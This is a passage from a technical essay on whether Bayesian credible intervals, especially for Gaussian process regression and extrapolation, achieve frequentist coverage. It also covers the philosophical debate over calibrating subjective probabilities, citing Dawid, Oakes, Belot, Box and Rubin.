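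Hadji and Szábo (2019) show in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors* that coverage can fail badly with a close relative of the squared-exponential kernel. They use the white noise model and give coefficient $i$ a prior variance of $a^{-1}e^{-i/a}$. A larger $a$ corresponds to a shorter length-scale, and they set $a$ using the marginal likelihood. Their credible set contains the curves whose average squared difference from the posterior mean, over the interval from 0 to 1, is below a threshold.

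The theorem applies to curves whose squared coefficients stay between two fixed multiples of $i^{-1-2\beta}$. Hadji and Szábo call these curves *self-similar* because they are about equally rough at every scale. The coverage of the ball tends to zero for all of them. This remains true if the analyst enlarges the radius by a factor that grows with $n$, but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

The cause is that, beyond some frequency, the prior variances decrease exponentially, while the true coefficients decrease only as a power of $i$. The length-scale selected by the marginal likelihood is too long to make up for this difference. The bias then exceeds the radius by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, so enlarging the radius by any constant factor is not enough once $n is large enough. The problem gets worse slowly, because $\sqrt{\log n}$ rises only from 2.6 to 3.7 as $n$ goes from a thousand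 to a million.

The result is better for very smooth curves, whose coefficients also decrease exponentially. Hadji and Szábo show that if $\sum_i \theta_i^2 e^{2\gamma i}$ is bounded for some $\gamma \ge 1/2$, the coverage of a ball enlarged by a sufficiently large constant tends to 100%. The theorem doesn't apply to the unenlarged ball, and this class of curves is much smaller than the class with a given finite smoothness.

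Hadji and Szábo also propose two fixes. One multiplies the radius by a constant times $\log n$, and the other multiplies the estimated $a$ by $\log n$ and the radius by a constant. They tested both without the constants, in ordinary regression with a squared-exponential kernel. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for one curve over 100 datasets of 1,000 observations each.

| Method | $x=0.25$ | $x=0.32$, the curve's peak | $x=0.75$ | Average width |
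|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Interval widened by $\log n$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| $a$ multiplied by $\log n$ | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

With the standard method, coverage at $x=0.25$ was 84% with 100 observations, and coverage fell with more data. At the peak, the posterior mean is too flat and the interval almost always misses the true value. Hadji and Szabó prefer the second repair because it gives narrower intervals, but it still missed the peak in half of the datasets. A single curve is weak evidence of how often such failures occur, but it shows that the problem affects the pointwise intervals people plot as well as balls of curves.

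### Why no set can be both small and safe for every curve

A better method of choosing the smoothness would not remove the difficulty entirely. Ideally, a 95% set would be small when the true curve is smooth and larger when it is rough, and would contain that curve 95% of the time in either case. Szabó and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Mark Low that no such set, Bayesian or not, exists in general.

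For example, let $n$ be a million and let curve A have only 20 nonzero coefficients. An analyst could hope to estimate A to within about $\sqrt{20/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0045$. Curve B adds a million high-frequency coefficients, each equal to plus or minus 0.000026, with signs unknown to the analyst. The noise in each observation is about 40 times as large as these coefficients. Even the sum of all million squared observations is only half a standard deviation higher under B than under A, so no test can reliably distinguish the two curves. Yet the distance between them is 0.026, almost six times 0.0045. A procedure that gives a small set around A when A is true will usually give a similar set when B is true, and that set will not contain B.

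Szabó and colleagues construct curves for which the marginal likelihood fails in this way. The curves' coefficients have long runs of zeros followed by larger values. At some sample sizes, the data reveal the coefficients only up to the end of a run of zeros, so the curve appears smoother than it is. The method then gives a prior that is too smooth and a credible set that is too small. Coverage tends to zero along a sequence of such sample sizes.

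To exclude these curves, Szabó and colleagues require a *polished tail*:

$$\sum_{i \ge N} \theta_i^2 \le L_0 \sum_{i=N}^{\rho N} \theta_i^2 \quad \text{for every } N \ge N_0,$$

where $L_0$, $N_0$ and $\rho$ are constants. The condition means that coefficients in the next block of frequencies give a fair indication of everything beyond. For curves that satisfy it, their own credible sets, whose prior variances fall as a power of $i$, do cover the truth after enlargement by a constant. Self-similar curves also satisfy it, so the failure of the squared-exponential prior is more serious, since it affects quite ordinary curves.

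Szabó and colleagues argue that the excluded curves are rare, partly because they are improbable under every prior in the family. That defence is reasonable for someone who believes one of those priors, but it again averages coverage over a prior. The data cannot confirm that a tail is polished, because the condition concerns coefficients hidden by the noise. Szabó and colleagues write that sets of this kind "extrapolate into aspects of the truth that are not visible in the data". This extrapolation is to finer detail, and it happens even at inputs surrounded by observations.

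Credible intervals can again agree with confidence intervals for some summaries of the curve that depend little on fine detail. An integral is an example, because rapid oscillations largely cancel in it. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) proves that credible intervals for integrals estimated from noisy observations can have at least the stated coverage in the limit. This requires setting the kernel's parameters so that the bias becomes negligible compared with the variation over repeated datasets.

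### Exact observations and an estimated scale

Engineers often use a Gaussian process as a fast substitute for a slow computer simulation. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (Jaber, Blot and colleagues, 2024) does this for a simulator of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear reactors. Such a simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so repeating the runs at fixed inputs produces an identical dataset. The interval at a given input therefore contains the true value in every repetition or in none.

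*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) defines coverage as the share of inputs at which the interval contains the function's value, with inputs drawn from the distribution that supplied the data. On a standard test function with 150 observations, maximum-likelihood parameters gave accurate but poorly calibrated predictions.

Theorists have studied how large the error can be compared with the posterior standard deviation. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, with a norm $\|f\|$ that is larger for functions that are larger or vary more. If the true function belongs to this space and the observations are exact, then

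$$|f(x) - m(x)| \le \|f\|\, s(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the posterior mean and $s(x)$ is the posterior standard deviation. An analyst who knew that $\|f\|$ was at most 1.96 could be certain that the 95% interval contained the function at every input.

Analysts rarely know the norm, so they multiply the kernel by a scale $\sigma^2$ and estimate it by maximum likelihood. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, show that the estimate is

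$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\|m\|}{\sqrt{n}} \le \frac{\|f\|}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The estimated scale therefore goes to zero as the number of observations grows. Functions in this space are smoother than typical draws from the Gaussian process, and maximum likelihood estimation accounts for this by reducing the scale.

The intervals may then become too narrow. Karvonen and colleagues prove that the error can outgrow the estimated standard deviation by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$, which they call slow overconfidence at worst. Wang (2020) proves in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* that the largest ratio of error to estimated standard deviation, over functions with norm at most 1, grows without limit. A fixed scale avoids this if the analyst knows an upper bound on the norm. With noisy observations, Wang finds that the tuning with the most accurate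 predictions cannot also give reliable intervals for every function in the space, a trade-off similar to the one for unknown smoothness.

The intervals can also be much too wide. Suppose an analyst observes $f(x)=x^2$ exactly at 100 evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 1 and uses the kernel $e^{-|x-x'|}$, the roughest of the standard Matérn kernels. The estimated scale $\hat\sigma$ is 0.11. At $x=0.5$, halfway between two observations, the error is 0.00002 and the 95% interval is ±0.016, about 700 times the error. This is consistent with a theorem by Karvonen and colleagues that the model becomes underconfident when the function is much smoother than the kernel.

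When parameters are estimated, coverage can therefore be either too low or too high. Reviewing these results, Pion and Vazquez conclude that credible sets with parameters chosen by marginal likelihood are not generally reliable unless the analyst corrects them or restricts the functions considered.

### Inputs outside the sampled region

The coverage theorems above all concern inputs in the region that the data fill, so none of them implies anything about coverage at $x=2$. Yang and colleagues sample inputs uniformly between 0 and 1 and study intervals at points in the same range. In the white noise model, the analyst observes the whole curve over that range and nothing outside it. Wang assumes that the observations fill the domain ever more densely, and Pion and Vazquez average over inputs from the distribution that produced the data.

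Without further assumptions, no procedure can guarantee coverage away from the data. Two smooth curves can be identical between 0 and 1, where the data lie, and differ by any amount at 2. Both produce the same data with the same probabilities, so any procedure gives the same distribution of intervals for both. If we keep the curve fixed between 0 and 1 and move its value at 2 further and further away, the coverage at 2 tends to zero.

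The theorem on prior-averaged coverage applies at every input, however far from the data, but only if true curves follow the analyst's Gaussian process both inside and outside the sampled region.

The inequality $|f(x) - m(x)| \le \|f\|\,s(x)$ also holds at every input in the domain, regardless of where the observations are. For the function $x^2$ observed between 0 and 1, the model predicts 0.37 at $x=2$, where the true value is 4. The norm of $x^2$ over the interval from 0 to 2 is 4.07 and $s(2)$ is 0.93, so the error bound is 3.78, and the actual error is 3.63. The norm over the sampled interval is only 1.13. An analyst with data from 0 to 1 could not determine the norm of 4.07, because it depends on the function beyond 1.

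Estimating the scale makes the intervals worse when extrapolating. With 100 observations, the 95% interval at $x=2$ is ±0.21 and the error is 18 times that half-width, although the same fitted model's interval at 0.5 was far too wide. With 10,000 observations between 0 and 1, the prediction at 2 is still 0.37, because under this kernel it depends only on the value at 1. But $\hat\sigma$ falls by a factor of ten, so the interval shrinks to ±0.021. Wang also studies an estimate of the scale that leaves out the division by $\sqrt{n}$. The interval at $x=2$ is then ±2.05 and no longer shrinks as the observations become denser, but it reaches only to 2.4, which is still below the true value.

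## Whether subjective probabilities must answer to frequencies

Far from the data, a Bayesian interval rests on the analyst's prior beliefs, without support from the observations or any coverage theorem. Subjective Bayesians defend such intervals by arguing that a probability is a degree of belief, so no frequency can show it to be wrong. They are right that a belief about a single event has no frequency to match, and that a person's beliefs about many events can be coherent and still be right less often than their probabilities suggest. But people who act on probabilities still have good reason to compare them with frequencies.

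### One event and many events

In May 2011, after American troops had killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama said that the decision to act had been "a 55/45 situation", because nobody knew for certain that bin Laden was there. He was there, but that one outcome neither confirms nor refutes the 55%.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers whether we can find the right probability for one event by grouping it with similar events. Suppose a student, Karl, is about to take a statistics exam. He has failed 10% of his exams, and 40% of students fail statistics. Both frequencies are relevant, but they differ, and neither uses all the information about Karl and the exam. Defining the group in more detail doesn't solve this, because eventually the group contains only Karl. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

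However, we can count how often the predicted events occur across many such forecasts. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a finite set of predictions calibrated if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. For example, suppose a frost costs a farmer 100 unless she spends 20 to protect the crop that night. On 50 nights the forecast gives a 10% chance of frost, so she expects to lose 10 a night without protection and decides against it. If frost comes on five of those nights, the forecasts are calibrated and she loses the 500 she expected, while protection would have cost 1,000. If it comes on 15, she loses 1,500 and would have done better to protect the crop every night.

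Höltgen proves the general result that if predictions are calibrated within every group of events with the same stakes, the total expected utility equals the total utility the person actually receives. The farmer therefore has a practical reason to care about the count, whatever she thinks a probability is.

A person's probabilities can be coherent without matching observed frequencies. In a comment printed with Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Joseph Kadane gives the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, but will soon see an event they gave a probability of zero.

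### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

The main result of Dawid's 1982 paper is that coherent forecasters must nevertheless *expect* their probabilities to match the frequencies. Each day a forecaster gives a probability to some event, such as rain the next day, and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. Someone else selects a test set of days, but may use only information available before a day's outcome to decide whether to include it. The test set could contain every day, only days with a forecast near 30%, or only Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

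According to the theorem, if the test set keeps growing, the proportion of selected days on which the event happens approaches the average forecast for those days. This holds with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution. The days need not be independent or similar to each other. Without the restriction on the test set, the tester could select only dry days.

For the proof, number the selected days 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $Y_j$ be 1 if the event happens on selected day $j$ and 0 if it does not, let $p_j$ be the forecast, and let $e_j = Y_j - p_j$ be the error. Given everything the forecaster knows beforehand, $Y_j$ has expected value $p_j$, so the error has expected value zero. Now consider the weighted sum

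$$U_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e_j}{j}.$$

The next term always has expected value zero, as in a fair game, so $U_n$ is what mathematicians call a martingale. Its terms are uncorrelated, and each error has variance at most 1/4, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(U_n) \le \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{j^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41.$$

A martingale whose variance stays bounded converges to a finite limit with probability one. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average of the errors, $(e_1 + \dots + e_n)/n$, goes to zero. This average is the difference between the proportion of events that happened and the average forecast.

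The Hoeffding-Azuma inequality, a standard result for martingales, gives a version for finite records. After $n$ selected days, the forecaster's probability that the average forecast and the observed frequency differ by at least $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. For a difference of ten percentage points after 1,000 selected days, that is less than one in 200 million.

Dawid also applies the theorem to credible intervals. Suppose that every day a forecaster gives a 75% credible interval for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. Under the forecaster's own distribution, the next interval has a 75% probability of success whatever has happened so far, so the successes behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Among 1,000 intervals, the forecaster should expect 750 successes, with a standard deviation of 14. If only 600 succeed, the result is 11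 standard deviations below expectation.

The theorem concerns one actual sequence of predictions, whereas prior-averaged coverage averages over true values drawn from the prior. It also applies to predictions away from the data, because an analyst who knows each input before measuring the outcome can limit the test set to inputs far from all earlier ones. If that set keeps growing, a Bayesian model that makes 95% intervals must assign probability one to covering 95% of the outcomes in it.

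### Why bad results create a dilemma

Suppose the true curve is $x^2$ and a forecaster uses a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, a length-scale of 1, and signal and noise variances of 1. She predicts the outcome at $x=0$, measures it without error, then repeats this at 10, 20, 30 and so on. Inputs ten length-scales apart have almost no prior covariance, so every 95% interval is 0 ± 2.8. The outcomes are 0, 100, 400, 900 and so on, so every interval after the first misses. Under her model, the probability of missing 20 times in a row is about one in $10^{26}$, but after 20 misses she still gives the next interval a 95% probability of containing the outcome.

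Dawid shows that recalibrating forecasts made with feedback is incoherent. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, and the forecaster's next probability is again 30%. That 30% already takes into account the whole record, including the earlier shortfall. Changing it to 20% would assign two probabilities to the same event on the same information.

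Keeping the 30% is also unattractive. Many statisticians accept what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give a probability of zero to something that could happen. Miscalibration happens often, but under the theorem a coherent forecaster must give a probability of zero to being miscalibrated in the long run. Dawid writes that this shook his confidence that the theory of coherence applies universally.

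Dawid recommends that forecasters treat their own distribution as tentatively as a computer system for medical diagnosis, which its users would modify or discard if its predictions failed. The statistician George Box had proposed a similar view of Bayesian models. Dawid admits that revising a distribution this way is "intrinsically incoherent" and might not improve calibration.

A forecaster can respond to misses coherently if the prior allows for them from the start. Suppose the Gaussian process forecaster had given 1% prior probability to a signal variance of 10,000 and the rest to a variance of 1. After the miss at $x=10$, almost all of the posterior probability would move to the larger value, and the interval at $x=20$ would be 0 ± 196. That width is much more sensible, but the interval still misses the curve, which is at 400. The forecaster would also be as certain of long-run calibration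 under this larger model as under the smaller one. Dawid explains that, under weak conditions, this certainty is justified if the model includes the process that generates the data and the prior excludes none of the possible parameter values, but the forecaster cannot know that both are true.

### No prior is calibrated for every sequence

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent distribution would be calibrated whatever happened. In a one-page paper of 1985, Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that there is no such distribution. The proof lets the weather depend on the forecast. When the forecaster gives rain a probability of $x$, the true probability of rain is

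$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } x \le \tfrac{1}{2}, \\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac{1}{2}. \end{cases}$$

$f(x)$ never equals the forecast $x$. If the forecast is 30%, the probability of rain is 80%, and if the forecast is 70%, the probability is 30%. The frequency of rain among days with a 30% forecast therefore approaches 80%. This construction works against any prior, because $f$ depends only on the forecasts that the prior produces.

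Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, gives an even simpler version in which it snows on every day when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%, and on no other day.

This does not contradict Dawid's theorem. Each day Belot's adversary chooses an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half, so the forecaster's probability for the first $n$ outcomes is at most $2^{-n}$. This is less than one in a million after 20 days and zero in the limit. Dawid's theorem allows failures that have zero probability under the forecaster's distribution, and Oakes shows that every distribution has such failures.

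The weather does not depend on the forecasts, so the adversary is a mathematical device and not a realistic threat. It rules out a guarantee of calibration for every sequence, but it is not evidence that calibration is rare in practice. Dawid cites a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler, which found that experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated on the whole.

A forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run even against an adversary, if the forecaster may randomise and the adversary must choose each day's outcome without seeing that day's forecast. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) describes this game and states that some forecasters are calibrated against every strategy of the adversary. These forecasters don't need to know anything about how the adversary chooses, so long-run calibration is poor evidence that a forecaster understands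 the weather.

### What calibration leaves out

Suppose it rains every second day. One forecaster always gives rain a 50% probability, and another gives 100% before wet days and 0% before dry days. Both are calibrated, but the second is far more useful. *Calibeating* (2022) uses two forecasters like these to show why the calibration score is a poor way to identify experts. It recommends also looking at the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecasts separate days with different outcomes.

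Scoring calibration over a short record can also reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% on nine days, and it rained on four of them. She now thinks rain is 90% likely. If she says 50% anyway and it rains, as she expects, her 50% forecasts will match the frequency of rain perfectly, with five wet days out of ten. Her expected calibration score, for which lower is better, is 0.001 if she says 50% and 0.012 if she says 90%. The Brier score avoids this problem, since her expected penalty for the day is 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.09 if she says 90%.

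Dawid notes that this kind of cheating has limited success, since a tester can choose other test sets. His example is a forecaster who treats days as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior. After $r$ wet days out of $n$, the forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose that 80% of wet days follow wet days and that half of all days are wet. The forecast and the overall frequency of rain both approach 50%. But if the test set contains only the days after rain, the frequency is 80% and the forecaster clearly fails.

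Passing every such test would be far more demanding. In a later paper, Dawid explains that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test that this information allows, their forecasts must eventually agree. In the long run, frequencies therefore determine almost everything about the probabilities. But no method is guaranteed to find these forecasts. Anyone could also change a finite number of them without affecting any long-run frequency, so even this strict standard does not determine the probability that Karl will fail statistics.

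### Replies from subjective Bayesians

Kadane accepts Dawid's theorem but not the dilemma. He sees nothing unreasonable in expecting eventual calibration, since the theorem describes what a person expects after learning forever. No finite record contradicts a statement about a limit. A full probability distribution would also have to specify the forecaster's response to every possible record, including new data and new meteorological theories. A forecaster who had specified all this would have no obvious reason to change the distribution when one of those records occurred.

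This is a good defence of an ideal Bayesian, but as Kadane himself says, nobody can specify such a distribution. The Gaussian process forecaster who misses 20 times in a row chose a convenient kernel and left out possibilities that she would have taken seriously if someone had mentioned them. She did not decide in advance to ignore such a record, so revising the model corrects an incomplete statement of her beliefs.

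*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) offers a further reply. It considers *exchangeable* events, meaning events whose order does not affect their joint probability. A forecaster who learns no outcomes along the way expects to be calibrated on such events only if she regards them as independent.

For example, the museum analyst who had seen ten artists gives each further artist a 20% probability of having been born in 1965 or later. If she makes 10,000 such forecasts before seeing any outcomes, the proportion of younger artists will be close to the unknown $\pi$. She thinks $\pi$ could easily be 10% or 30%, so she does not expect the frequency to match her 20%. If she saw the outcomes as they came in, her forecasts would move towards $\pi$.

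A plotted uncertainty band is also a set of forecasts made without feedback. Suppose an analyst tests the line fitted to three points at −1, 0 and 1 by later measuring 1,000 outcomes very far from the origin. Nearly all of them will fall inside the 95% band if the true slope lies in its 95% credible interval, and almost none will if it doesn't. Under the model, there is a 95% chance of nearly complete success and a 5% chance of nearly complete failure. The expected share inside the band is 95%, but a share near 95% has almost no probability. The 1,000 measurements provide roughly one test of the band because they all depend on the same slope.

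Frank Lad goes further in *The calibration question* (1984), arguing that a limiting frequency is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event. He defines calibration for a person's whole body of opinion and proves that every coherent opinion is well calibrated under this definition. He also thinks a subjectivist can reasonably attribute some bad results to luck, but must weigh this against the possibility that their knowledge was inadequate.

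A definition that every coherent person satisfies cannot identify bad forecasters. Lad's point about luck is more helpful, because a forecaster's own distribution specifies how much bad luck to expect. If she gives each of 1,000 temperatures a 50% chance of exceeding the median she stated for it, luck could easily explain 520 that do. Luck is not a plausible explanation for 800, which is 19 standard deviations above the expected 500.

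### A frequentist defence of personal probability

The usual argument for making one's beliefs obey the laws of probability is that a person whose beliefs violate those laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, replaces the bets with frequencies. He proposes that the aim of a probability judgment is to be a reliable indicator of actual frequencies, and that a set of judgments is unreasonable if it could not possibly achieve this.

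We can test this by adding more and more imaginary cases that the person would judge in exactly the same way. The judgments pass if some possible arrangement of the facts would bring the frequencies as close as we like to the stated probabilities. Van Fraassen proves that judgments pass if and only if they obey the laws of probability, with the addition rule applied to finitely many events.

Suppose someone says there is a 20% chance that it will rain all day, a 30% chance that it will be dry all day, and a 60% chance of one or the other. In any collection of days, the third frequency is the sum of the first two. The stated probabilities violate this rule by 10 percentage points, so at least one of them must differ from the actual frequency by more than 3 points, whatever the weather. If the person changes 60% to 50%, all three probabilities can match the frequencies exactly.

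In van Fraassen's example of how such mistakes arise, a person in Toronto uses two sources of information. The person looks up how often it rains or snows there and gives precipitation a probability of one in five, then sees a cold, overcast December sky and gives snow a probability of one in three. Each number may match the frequency in some group of days, but no single group can match both, because every snowy day is also a day with precipitation.

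The theorem gives a frequentist a reason to use the laws of probability for single events without having to solve the reference class problem. But it doesn't provide a better guarantee than coherence, because it requires only that calibration be possible. Someone who gives rain a 90% probability every day in a desert meets this requirement, since there could have been a collection of days on which it rained 90% of the time, but their forecasts still don't match the actual frequency of rain.

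### Does Bayesian learning require arrogance?

Dawid's theorem is one of several results in which Bayesians are certain of their eventual success. Another says that, with prior probability one, a Bayesian's probability for any hypothesis about an infinite sequence of observations converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Subjective Bayesians often cite this to show that the choice of prior matters less and less as evidence accumulates. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that it is instead a reason to reject Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because it makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

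Belot accepts that Bayesian learning works on easy problems. Any prior that gives some probability to every range of biases will lead to the truth about a coin's bias, apart from freak sequences of tosses. Belot's complaint concerns harder problems, such as learning whether a sequence of heads and tails is periodic, meaning that it repeats some fixed block forever. Every finite record is compatible with the sequence being periodic and with its not being periodic.

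Suppose a prior gives half its probability to a fair coin and half to a list of all periodic sequences. The sequence that is all heads gets 9/10 of the second half, the next sequence on the list gets 9/100, and so on. After ten heads, the posterior probability that the sequence is periodic is 99.9%. An adversary can now choose each toss to contradict the most probable periodic sequence that remains. Each such toss divides the remaining weight of the periodic sequences by at least ten, while the weight of the fair coin only halves. Five of these tosses are enough to bring the probability that the sequence is periodic below 50%. The adversary can then follow one of the surviving periodic sequences until that probability is high again, and repeat this forever.

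The Bayesian's opinion about such a sequence never settles, but her prior assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences on which she fails. Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and that failure is *typical* for priors like this one, which never become irreversibly committed. "Typical" is a term from topology that can be explained with a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence by as many tosses as they like. A type of sequence is typical if the second player can make the result belong to that type whatever the first player does.

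Belot uses the same game to show that failures of calibration are typical for every forecaster. On each turn, the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, until the average error on days with either high or low forecasts exceeds 25 percentage points.

A set can be topologically typical without being probable. If we toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads converges to one half with probability one, but Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that the set of sequences with this property is topologically negligible. A rule against being certain of a topologically negligible set would therefore forbid anyone from believing that a coin is fair. They argue that Belot does not need such a rule, because his objection is that Bayesians must give failure probability zero even where some modesty seems reasonable.

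In *Bayesian humility* (2016), Adam Elga replies that this modesty becomes permissible if Bayesians give up *countable additivity*. Under this axiom, the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected it because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Each ticket would need a probability of zero, and the zeros could not add up to one. Without the axiom, a Bayesian can give a positive probability to never reaching the truth, and Nielsen and Stewart show that this is possible for every typical set of failures.

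Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, object that these modest Bayesians may be no better off. In Elga's example, the hypothesis is that the frequency of heads tends to 90%. The Bayesian is sure to become certain about the hypothesis one way or the other and, according to her own prior, sure to be wrong. Once she is nearly certain, her modesty makes no difference to her decisions, because she bets and acts exactly like someone who gave failure no chance.

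Simon Huttegger argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that Belot's worry largely disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he uses Edward Nelson's version of probability theory, which includes infinitely large numbers. A sequence of coin tosses can then have a last toss whose position is larger than every ordinary finite number. If the coin is fair, ordinary evidence leaves the probability that the last toss is heads at one half, so a Bayesian can consistently believe that she will never get near the truth about that toss. She will still expect to learn about hypotheses that finite evidence can settle, such as those about the frequency of heads.

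Huttegger's reply works well for questions about the infinite future, which no one has to answer, but it does not remove the finite version of Dawid's dilemma. After 1,000 forecasts with feedback, a coherent forecaster must give a probability of less than one in 200 million to an average error of ten percentage points or more. Giving up countable additivity does not help. If the forecasts depend only on earlier yes-or-no outcomes, the calculation involves finitely many possibilities and never uses the axiom. Dawid also believed that his general conclusion did not depend on it. The practical problem is that forecasters are often wrong about their models, and a coherent distribution cannot include doubt about its own next forecast.

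### When we can check a subjective interval

Subjective intervals cannot always be checked against outcomes, though people sometimes conclude from these arguments that they never can. A single interval is nearly impossible to check, since one miss is compatible with any probability of success below 100%. An interval for a quantity that nobody will ever observe, such as the value of the underlying curve without noise, cannot be checked. A record of outcomes also cannot prove a person incoherent, since coherence concerns only whether the person's probabilities are consistent with one another.

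The claim is false for a collection of predictive intervals with known outcomes. We can compare the number of successes with the number the forecaster should have expected, as with van Nostrand's intervals in Wasserman's play. Suppose she makes 20 successive 95% intervals, learning each outcome before making the next. Under her own model, the probability that 12 or fewer succeed is about three in a million, so that result would be strong evidence against the model. This test doesn't require a frequentist definition of probability or any assumption about the events' true probabilities.

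The check has limited power with so few intervals. Even a calibrated forecaster has a 7.5% probability of 17 or fewer successes, so one whose intervals succeed only 85% of the time would often pass. The tester must also choose the intervals without knowing their outcomes, or the result could be due to selection. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid calls calibration a "sanity check" because failing it discredits the forecaster's whole distribution, but passing it does not show that she is using her information well.

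Predictions far from the data are harder to check because accuracy elsewhere is little evidence of accuracy there, as the example of the straight line fitted to $x^2$ showed. A direct check requires measurements at distant inputs. If the analyst makes all the distant predictions from one fitted model, as in the example of the 1,000 outcomes, their errors may share a cause, and checking them all may amount to little more than one test. If she instead updates the model after each measurement, every outcome is a new test. But each outcome then becomes part of the data, so later predictions near that input are no longer extrapolations.

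## Testing and correcting Bayesian intervals with observed errors

Under Dawid's dilemma, a coherent forecaster cannot recalibrate, but many practising Bayesians still check their models against frequencies and change the ones that fail. Another approach is to keep the model and use its observed errors to set the width of its intervals. Both approaches need observed errors, which are not available far from the data.

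### Estimation and criticism

Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, argues that science needs two kinds of inference. Estimation takes the model as given and finds its parameters, and Bayes' rule does this completely. Criticism asks whether the data could plausibly have come from the model at all, which Box thinks requires frequentist reasoning. The two correspond to the two factors in

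$$p(y, \theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The posterior $p(\theta \mid y)$ contains everything the model implies about $\theta$, but it does not show whether the model is adequate. The other factor of the joint distribution $p(\theta, y)$ is $p(y)$, the probability the model gave the data before they were observed. An analyst can use it to criticise the model by calculating how likely the model was to produce data at least as improbable as these.

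Box's example has a Beta(4, 16) prior, which is also the museum analyst's posterior after seeing ten artists, none born in 1965 or later. Suppose eight of the next ten were. Under her distribution, the probability of a count at least as improbable as eight is 0.0013, so she has good reason to doubt her assumptions. If she updates anyway, she gets a Beta(12, 18) distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Nothing in that posterior shows that the data conflicted with her earlier distribution.

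Box objects to criticising a model by comparing its posterior probability with those of other models, because this only ranks the models someone has thought of. If three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, the third looks nearly certain. But if a fourth model that nobody considered is a thousand times more probable than the other three together, the third model's probability is about 0.001.

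*Calibrated Bayes* (Little, 2006) also recommends using Bayesian methods for inference under a model and frequentist methods for developing and checking models. It quotes Donald Rubin's advice to be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice". The advice comes from *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984), which argues that frequency calculations should be among a Bayesian's tools.

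Rubin (2019), in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, proposes using Bayesian models to create procedures and then testing their coverage in more general situations than the models assume. He thinks coverage matters most for true values that could plausibly have produced the observed data, and he calls a procedure that does well on this test conditionally calibrated.

Two earlier coverage failures differ by this criterion. The ten-artist analyst's interval has zero coverage if the true proportion is 5%, and her data make that value plausible, because a sample of ten would then contain no younger artists 60% of the time. For the line fitted to three points, coverage at $x=3$ is only 30% if the true slope is 5. But if the outcomes at −1, 0 and 1 are −1, 0 and 1, the least-squares slope is 1 with a standard error of 0.71, so a slope of 5 is almost six standard errors away. An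 analyst with those outcomes can reasonably ignore the poor coverage at that slope.

Rubin's criterion is less helpful away from the data. Curves that agree between −1 and 1 match the observations equally well, however much they differ at $x=10$, so the criterion cannot exclude any of them. The analyst has to decide in advance which curves to consider plausible.

### Posterior predictive checks

Box's check is sensitive to the prior even when the prior hardly affects the posterior, and Little points out that this causes trouble for models with noninformative priors. A *posterior predictive check* uses the fitted model instead. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a dataset the size of the real one, and repeats this many times. She then compares a feature of the real data with the same feature of the simulated datasets. Rubin stresses that this tests only whether the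 model can generate data like the real data.

When a straight line is fitted to measurements at −1, 0 and 1, one useful feature to check is the sum of the two outer outcomes minus twice the middle one. It is zero for any straight line, so in the simulated datasets it varies only because of noise. With a noise variance of 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$. For the outcomes 9, −20, 11 it equals 60, more than 24 standard deviations from zero. These outcomes therefore fail the check, even though they had no effect on the width of the Bayesian band.

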